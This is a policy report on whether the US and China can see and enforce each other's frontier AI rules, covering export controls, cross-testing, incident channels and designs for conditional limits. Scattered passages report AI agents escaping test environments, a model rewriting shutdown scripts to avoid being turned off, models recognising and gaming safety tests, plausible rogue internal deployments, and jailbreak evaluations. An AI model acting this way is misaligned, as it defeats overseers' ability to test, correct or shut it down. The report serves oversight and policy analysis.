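The prohibited AI technologies include tools that generate and alter malicious code. China would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted list includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the list also covers models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's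 Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold. American laws base their thresholds on training compute rather than parameter count.

A Chinese company with a restricted model could still easily offer it abroad in several ways. The table follows the commerce ministry's published answers to reporters (2026).

| How the company offers the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Not covered |
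| As a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not covered |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| By publishing it as open source | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| By installing it on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, with the usual licensing process |

The ministry said exporters with an automatic licence would basically be able to export as soon as they reported the transaction. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. The controls would therefore do little to stop Chinese developers from publishing powerful open-weight models.

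#### Restraint, retaliation or security policy?

The draft does not appear to be retaliation for the June directive, because it does not hurt American users or companies. Americans could go on using Chinese models over the internet, while the June directive had cut foreigners off from two American models completely. China also published the draft more than three months after the directive ended, when it had less reason to retaliate because Washington had backed down. The draft covers 17 technologies in solar power and biomedicine, which have nothing to do with Anthropic.

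China could instead be responding to the much older American controls on chips, which Washington has not lifted. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the draft "can be seen as a response" to Western restrictions on AI and other key technologies. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan complained that certain countries were holding back Chinese research while forcing technology transfers, and said updates to the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. On this account, China is responding to foreign policy, but to protect an advantage in the race.

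The main evidence for reciprocal restraint is China's ban on exporting malicious-code tools. The commerce ministry said that such tools could endanger humanity's common security if criminals or other non-state groups obtained them, and that AI must stay under human control. Americans would benefit if the ban kept these tools from spreading. But the ministry did not ask the United States to adopt a similar ban or say that China would drop its own if the United States refused. The ban also wouldn't stop anyone from developing or using the tools inside China.

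The ministry described the revision as routine and said it was not directed at any country. It noted that all major economies had imposed export controls of some kind, and that China had drawn on common international practice. This is the closest either government has come to citing the other's rules in explaining its own. However, the ministry cited foreign controls as a precedent for restricting exports, not as restraint that China was reciprocating. This is evidence of learning or a search for legitimacy.

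Domestic industry seems to have influenced the details more than American policy did. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials had asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The draft would instead offer automatic licences to Chinese companies that have chips made abroad. The ministry said it had consulted major companies and considered their needs. The best explanation is therefore that China was pursuing its own security policy, though the American directive may have influenced the timing.

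### Could either side change the other's mind?

McGuire doubts that talks will lead China to accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 dialogue to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He recommends a dialogue confined to safety, together with much tighter export controls to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Chinese leaders would then fear American models enough to want limits on both sides.

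Washington has followed this advice only partly. It tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, but it held the first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, where China can more easily link safety to chips.

McGuire's strategy would also give the United States a two-year lead, and with it less reason to accept limits on its own models. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in the negotiations. He says any agreement now would be impossible to verify, yet he expects a more advanced United States to deter Chinese cheating because its superior AI could detect it. The pressure might also convince Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

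Others expect limited progress without such pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC News they thought modest steps could still prepare the way for closer diplomacy. Zhao Qiuyan, a Chinese industry researcher, told Global Times that the October draft was a new way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. If both governments came to see such controls as non-proliferation, they would have a common purpose to build on, although Zhao did not suggest that China's controls should depend on American ones.

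A binding Chinese law as strong as SB 53 might do more to change American minds. Legislators who support safety rules could then answer the race argument by pointing out that Chinese developers have the same duties. In the payoff model, the cost of an American rule would fall from c to c′, which could make the rule worth keeping. The law would also be easy for China to adopt, since SB 53 requires little of developers.

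The filing system gives some reason for doubt. It already goes further than SB 53 by letting officials hold up a launch, yet Trump has still argued that stronger American rules would help China. Sceptics who think China breaks its commitments would probably dismiss a new statute too. They might take it more seriously if Chinese regulators publicly penalised a leading developer for ignoring its own safety plan.

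## Whether each government can see the other's enforcement

A government that wanted to tie its AI rules to its rival's would need to know whether the rival enforced its own. Skipping a safety test leaves no physical trace, unlike a nuclear test, which seismometers can detect from another continent. Outsiders have to rely on what regulators and companies publish, what comes out in court and how the finished models behave.

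### What China publishes and what it keeps private

The CAC's registers are the easiest Chinese evidence to find. Anyone can look up the 1,245 services that were on the national register at the end of October 2026. But the register lists only services that completed the process. It would look the same whether companies had submitted 1,300 services, with about 4 percent failing or still waiting, or 5,000, with about 75 percent failing or still waiting. The register is therefore weak evidence of how strict officials are.

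The CAC also announces enforcement campaigns. The first phase of its 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, which suggests that it pursues companies that break its rules. But an American official can't tell from that total whether any of those products used a frontier model, or whether any of the problems were related to catastrophic risk.

Chinese courts give more detail about individual cases, but the best-known cases concern harms other than frontier risk. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan because its service had generated images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman without permission. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion chatbot to prison over obscene content. These cases show that Chinese courts hold AI developers liable for some harms, but they are not evidence that anyone has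 been held liable for neglecting frontier risk.

Test results from state-affiliated bodies are more relevant. In July 2025, CAICT released its evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so readers can tell that some Chinese models did badly but not which ones. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to register.

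Chinese companies publish few safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and nine of those had results available by launch. The count includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests, and companies may have run tests privately. Even so, a foreign official could not use these published results to confirm that Chinese developers routinely test for dangerous capabilities.

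The CAC does not publish the most useful records of its enforcement: the assessment files that companies submit, a list of the services it has refused, and the instructions it gives developers informally. When Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, outsiders could see the delay but could not tell whether officials had asked for it.

China may also have little frontier enforcement for the US to see. In an interview highlighted by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who helped shape Chinese AI policy debates, explained that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China therefore partly passes the visibility check for its content rules but fails it for frontier risk.

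### What American enforcement reveals

A Chinese analyst can learn more from American developers' own documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and risk summaries, so anyone can compare what a developer promised with what it reports at release.

The analyst still has incomplete information because developers can redact sensitive details. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers have to describe what they removed only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

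Incident reports are harder to see. Developers submit them and their summaries of risks from internal use through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California's public records law does not apply to either. State officials may share incident reports with legislators, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

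From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents. CalMatters (2025) notes that it will be anonymous, so the public will not learn which models were involved. If the summary listed 12 incidents, a reader in Beijing could not tell whether they all happened at one company or at 12 different ones.

#### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make confidential information public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of testing models that it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

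China's state news agency covered the case within a day. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, the company's public statements covered at most about a third of the incidents.

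The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The case is therefore stronger evidence that California enforces its laws against AI developers than that SB 53 restrains them. Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The order could matter far more to OpenAI than the fines because it might affect how the company tests its models.

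Chinese officials could see the case as a sign that an American state will take a leading developer to court, or they could focus on the allegation that the developer lost control of its agents dozens of times. OpenAI's defence would do little to reassure them. Its spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

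Federal enforcement is less visible. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, but such documents normally stay confidential unless a case goes to court. The cyber tests under Trump's June order are classified, so a Chinese official can know that they exist but not how hard they are, which developers took part or whether anyone acted on the results.

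| Evidence | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Public, but only for services that completed filing | None in force; New York's begins in 2027 |
| Developers' safety plans | Voluntary | Public under SB 53, with redactions |
| Penalties | Mostly totals from campaigns | Public once a case reaches court |
| Government-linked test results | Partly public, mostly anonymous | Some public, others classified or confidential |
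| Incident reports | Not public | Not public; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
| Models used only in-house | Almost nothing | Confidential summaries to California |

The Chinese government can see part of how SB 53 is enforced, because the law's main documents are public, but it cannot see enforcement under the federal testing system. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while letting public bodies verify their claims. The report argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both improvements would help Californian officials first, and would help Chinese officials only if California published more of its findings.

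### Testing the rival's models

Each government can also learn something on its own by testing the other country's models. American testers have an advantage because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while Chinese testers can usually reach the leading American models only through the developers' services.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, and used the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models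 in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would usually be harder.

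The institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3's release and before the planned release of its weights. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations, but it still reported on Chinese models in July. Governments may also know more than they publish. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stalled inside the government.

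Chinese organisations also test American models, so Chinese officials can get some evidence about those models from a domestic source. Concordia AI, in Beijing, includes them in its monitoring platform, which uses benchmarks and red-teaming. One early round found that, over a year, the highest risk score on record had risen by 31 percent for cyber offence, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores. In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

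Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests a Chinese model in more depth, comparing it with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in five areas of risk. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave the company no veto over the findings. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas.

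### What a weak safeguard shows

CAISI's results support the view that China's rules demand too little on frontier risk, but they are much weaker evidence about whether officials enforce those rules. The compulsory tests do not cover help with cyberattacks, so GLM-5.2 could provide it without Z.ai having broken any filing rule.

CAISI also tested only the downloaded weights, on its own servers, whereas Chinese regulators supervise Z.ai's service, which may have extra filters. CAISI warned that tests of the service might give different results. Concordia's work on DeepSeek shows how large the difference can be. DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, while guardrails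 improved its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points.

A better test of Chinese enforcement would put questions about the 31 official risks, in Chinese, to services on the CAC's register. An American evaluation from 2025 came somewhat closer to this, although it did not focus on enforcement. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American models to politically sensitive questions. CAISI counted this as a defect, but one would expect the same result if China's content rules influenced how developers train their models. DeepSeek's most secure model was also 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. Together, the results suggest that the company paid more attention to political content than to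 security.

Strong safeguards can be equally misleading as evidence of enforcement, because a developer may add them to satisfy customers, avoid bad publicity or comply with a foreign law. To link a safeguard to a domestic rule, an analyst would need to know what the developer did before the rule existed or what regulators asked it to change.

The testers' interests also affect whether others trust their results. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the centre's 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" when they were published. A Chinese official could dismiss the results as advertising, just as an American official might distrust a report that DeepSeek had paid for.

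Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months. Concordia saw frequent signs of such awareness on some of its loss-of-control tests and advised caution in interpreting the results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Part of its report is classified, so the public can't judge all its evidence.

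### How long a lapse could stay hidden

Suppose a developer secretly stops running the safety tests that its government requires. Foreign testers examine every model it releases, and each release has an independent 0.3 probability of exposing the lapse. The probability that the testers discover the lapse within four releases is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. They would need nine releases to reach 0.95.

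Whether that is fast enough depends on how much each government cares about the future. In the earlier free-riding example, restraint could survive a delay of 13 periods if both governments were patient, but only two if they expected the race to end soon. If each release counts as one period, the testers have a 99 percent chance of exposing the lapse within 13 releases, but only a 51 percent chance within two. Testing might therefore reassure patient governments but not those that think the race is almost over.

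False alarms complicate this. Suppose each release from a developer that runs its tests has a 0.1 probability of looking like a lapse, perhaps because a new jailbreak defeats good safeguards. Over four releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If an official initially thinks the developer is equally likely to run its tests or skip them, at least one alarm in four releases should raise the official's estimate that it skips them from 50 to about 69 percent. Four releases without an alarm should lower that estimate from 50 to about 27 percent. Neither result would be strong enough evidence to justify dropping a safety rule.

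The releases may not be independent either. If there were a 50 percent chance that the model could fool every foreign test, the probability that four releases would expose the lapse would be only 0.38, and more releases could not raise it above 0.5.

When a company keeps a model internal, foreign testers have no release to examine, so they can learn almost nothing about a lapse in enforcement, however long it lasts. In one of the occasional exceptions, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the research group METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. No Chinese company took part. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge.

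Accidents can also reveal what a company does internally, as the Hugging Face break-in did. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident the developer has not noticed. Employees may be a better source, much as a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to American authorities, but not those who tell a foreign government.

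### Proposals to make enforcement more visible

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could reveal some of what confidentiality rules now hide. Its value will depend on what each side is required to report. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify if the governments agreed to report every case in which a model left its test environment and entered someone else's computers. If each side can choose what to report, silence could mean either that nothing happened or that officials chose not to report it. Alerts would also cover only failures, so they would not show whether developers carry out routine tests.

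The United States could test Chinese models faster without an agreement. *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. A Chinese translation of the report (2026) introduces it as the work of hawks who want to suppress China, so the assessments might do little to build trust. They would also have to be less thorough than CAISI's study of GLM-5.2, which was completed 22 days after the model's release.

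Mutual recognition of tests would go further, with each government accepting results from approved testers in the other country, as trading partners sometimes do for electrical goods. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could be a first step. The two governments would then need common tests for frontier risk, rules on who pays the testers and a way to check that the model tested was the one the company released. Concordia AI has some relevant experience, since the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

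Monitoring computing power could cover models that companies never release. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account of its training runs. This might detect a large secret run, but it would not show whether the company tested the resulting model. Satellite images would reveal even less, because they can show the size of a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

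| Proposal | What the rival would learn | Main gap | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a serious failure occurred | Depends on honest reporting | Reveals weaknesses before companies fix them |
| Rapid tests of released models | What a model can do and refuses to do | Misses internal models | Shows attackers which safeguards fail |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Whether a model passed agreed tests | Needs common tests and trusted testers | Gives foreigners closer access to models |
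| Compute monitoring | Whether a large training run took place | Says little about safety | Exposes data centres and training methods |

All of these measures could help a rival's spies. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to make the inspected country less secure. The problem seems especially serious for AI, because an inspector who learned how a model works might be able to copy some of its abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. Members of Congress who believe that would be reluctant to give Chinese testers special access.

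Governments could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by having a neutral tester share only the date of a test, the type of test and whether the model passed. A spy would gain little from such a report, but the rival government would have to trust the tester. Giving the rival access to the prompts, answers and weights would make the result more convincing, but it would also make secrets easier to steal. Public penalties avoid much of this problem. If the CAC announced that it had suspended a leading developer's service for skipping a biological risk test, American officials would learn that the rule had real consequences without China having to reveal how the model worked.

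## Turning existing rules into limits on frontier AI

No regulator in China or the United States can yet stop a model for failing a biological risk test, because neither country's binding rules contain one. Both countries do have some of the machinery that such a limit would need. A limit on frontier AI has at least six parts:

- a definition of the models it covers
- a duty to report on them to the authorities
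- a test of the skills that make a model dangerous
- a trigger, meaning the finding that brings the limit into play
- a power to stop training, release or internal use
- a penalty for anyone who defies it

The table scores the main rules in force and the two bills before Congress.

| Part | Chinese filing | State laws | June federal order | FRONTIER Act (pending) | AI Kill Switch Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
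| Definition | Partial: public services that can influence opinion | Yes: training compute | Partial: classified cyber threshold | Yes: compute, spending and revenue | Yes: spending on compute, and revenue |
| Duty to report | Partial: content and service risks | Yes | No | Yes | Partial: inspections after an order |
| Test of dangerous skills | No | No: left to developers | Partial: cyber only, and voluntary | Partial: outside verifiers for the largest developers | No |
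| Trigger | Partial: pass marks, but for content | Partial: each developer's own thresholds | No | Yes: imminent catastrophic risk | Yes: a listed incident |
| Power to stop | Yes, for public services | No | No | Yes, for limited periods | Yes, after an incident |
| Penalty | Partial: warnings and suspension | Yes, but small | No | Yes | Yes |

China could close the main gap in its rules fastest, because regulators could add frontier tests to the filing process without waiting for an AI law. The tests would still not cover open-weight models or models used only in-house.

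In the United States, Congress or a state legislature would have to create the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has most of the necessary provisions, but its trigger depends on an official's judgement, and a commerce secretary who didn't want to act could find that a risk was not yet imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act has a more definite trigger, but someone may already have been hurt by the time officials can act.

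American companies have also made a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, though it allows that legislators may eventually want to put the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Of the six parts, the accord supplies at most one, an outside check, and the auditor reports to the company's board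 rather than to the government.

### Testers without authority and regulators without testers

CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories can test frontier models but cannot block their release. State attorneys general, who can take developers to court, have no comparable testing staff. In early August, the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review the testing framework that agencies had written under the June order (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The framework made the testing procedure clearer but did not give anyone the authority to act on the results.

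In China, the CAC can hold up a launch, but much of the expertise in frontier testing is at CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Regulators and technical experts can work together quickly when the danger is familiar. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and how central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. A limit on Alibaba's or DeepSeek's best model would be harder to impose, because the OpenClaw restrictions dealt with ordinary security risks in workplaces the state already controlled.

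Giving testers more power could leave them with less information. Developers have a reason to show CAISI less of an unreleased model if a bad result could delay its launch, so the law would also have to compel access. One solution is to keep the tester and the regulator separate but require the regulator to respond to each adverse finding within a fixed time and publish its reasons. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by having outside verifiers refer imminent dangers to the commerce secretary, who could also consult CAISI's testers.

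### Safety plans in China's emergency system

The researchers behind *Frontier Safety Policies*, most of them at Chinese universities, propose to close the Chinese gap with the four-phase procedure that officials already use for other emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Applied to frontier AI, the phases would work roughly like this:

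- Prevention and preparedness: the developer names dangerous levels of capability and decides in advance which safeguards each one requires.
- Monitoring and early warning: the developer tests its models repeatedly, and companies that rent out computing power watch for models copying themselves.
- Response and rescue: the developer restricts or suspends access to a dangerous model, including for its own staff, and tells the authorities.
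- Recovery and reconstruction: investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and the developer revises its plan and rehearses similar emergencies.

A developer safety plan covers the first two phases. The researchers would require such a plan, and passing results on tests for dangerous capabilities, for approval on the generative AI register. In the plan, the company would at least set several thresholds above its current model's abilities and describe what it would do on reaching each. Developers might have to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results.

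The proposal leaves open whether developers or regulators would set the thresholds. If developers set them, China's rules would share the main weakness of SB 53, although the CAC could at least send back a plan that was too lax. Experience with voluntary plans is a reason for regulators to set the thresholds. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had not published a plan by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

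The researchers acknowledge that such plans work best against dangers that testers can anticipate. They also expect problems on both sides, since companies that audit themselves may underreport and government tests may become rigid. The proposal would also have the same gap on open weights as the filing system.

### Compute, dangerous skills or perplexity

A limit also has to apply to something officials can measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts proposals to slow AI into input limits on resources such as computing power, safety gates that a model must clear, and speed limits on how much progress developers may make in a given time. He would combine all three. He expects that without a worked-out method, politicians will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.

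#### Training compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model's skills until it exists. The paper also describes how rules could grow from these thresholds. A duty to notify the government of a large training run could become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually a requirement to get approval. Data centres could report how customers use their chips, and auditors could send randomly chosen chips a coded challenge that a chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer too late. Finally, after independent tests, regulators could decide whether a model can be released.

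Governments could enforce all this by withholding advanced chips from developers that refused. Belfield points out that many stages of chip production have only one to three suppliers, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. It could offer to sell China some of them in exchange for a Chinese limit, though that would shrink the American lead.

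Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute, but better training methods weaken that link. One response is to limit all the compute that companies spend on improving AI, including experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define such work so that companies can't avoid the limit by relabelling it as safety research or product development. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. An auditor would need to know what each large computing job was for, and neither country's developers would willingly show that to the other government.

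#### Dangerous-capability tests

Limits based on test results address the harm most directly. A rule could forbid the release of any model, whatever its size, that helps more than a set share of novices complete a laboratory task. However, a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested, and thieves can steal the weights before testing ends. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

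#### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a third measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model gives each correct token tᵢ a probability pᵢ, its loss over n tokens is −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. For example, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

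Pachocki published OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. He wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary on it, Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI's two principles indeed do not name a level at which anyone must stop.

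Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and so misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which include these OpenAI models:

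| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan adds that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the evaluation. A cap might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

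Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on another capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, if the frontier gained ten points a year, models held at the cap would still gain about five. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially once a cap had pushed developers to find other ways to improve their models.

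Perplexity can still be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that OpenAI's figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. A regulator watching only compute might have missed part of that jump if it came from more efficient training. Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone, whereas Pachocki also wants other measurements.

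| Measure | When officials can know it | Main blind spot | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient methods | Data-centre reports and audits |
| Dangerous-capability tests | After training, sometimes during it | Models that hide skills | Its own tests, if it can reach the model |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Its own tests, if it has the pretrained model |

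Compute is best for deciding which developers must report, and capability tests are best for deciding whether a model may go further. Perplexity could warn of a sudden jump in capability between tests. For now, though, it would be a poor basis for a US-China limit, because each company measures loss with its own code and, as Kaplan says, outsiders can compare only the trends. American officials could calculate perplexity themselves if a Chinese company published its pretrained model, but Chinese officials could not do the same for a closed American model.

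### A clause that binds only while the rival holds back

Pachocki presents his measurements as a contribution to the pacing that Amodei has called for. Amodei's own proposal to pace the frontier ends in an agreement with China, so American developers would have to start slowing down before Beijing had promised anything. In the payoff model, they would pay the full cost c at first and the lower cost c′ only if China followed. Leicht thinks Congress and the White House may soon accept that, because the American lead is large enough. Legislators who are less sure could write the condition into the law itself, as Congress did for nuclear tests in 1992. An outline might read:

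1. The law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models the developer or the government uses only internally.
2. Nobody may release such a model, publish its weights or use it extensively in-house if it exceeds set thresholds for biological, cyber or autonomous skills, until a designated tester confirms that its safeguards are adequate.
3. This limit applies unless a named official finds, on evidence given to the legislature, that the rival country has no similar limit or is not enforcing it on its leading developers.
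4. Before making that finding, the official must put the evidence to the rival government and wait 60 days for an answer.
5. The finding suspends the limit for six months. It can be renewed only on new evidence.
6. For the first 90 days, one country's suspension does not entitle the other to suspend its own limit.
7. Testing, incident reporting and protection of model weights continue whatever the rival does.

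The last provision covers duties whose domestic benefits justify their burdens. Making them conditional on China's conduct would turn a case of harmony into a bargain, and a Chinese lapse would then also leave Americans less protected from American models. Only the limit on release and use needs a condition, because it might put a developer behind its competitors.

China could adopt a matching rule through the State Council. The rule would have to cover published weights and in-house use, which the filing system does not. Otherwise, American officials would see a limit that lacks its most important parts.

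Each government would need evidence of several things:

| What it needs to know | Washington, looking at China | Beijing, looking at the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is in force | A published rule with frontier tests | A statute, since a president can revoke an order |
| Leading developers take the tests | Dates and results for named models | The same, including for models tested in secret |
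| A failure has consequences | A named company that had to wait | A suspension order or court record |
| No large project escapes the limit | Reports on state and military computing | Reports on federal and in-house computing |

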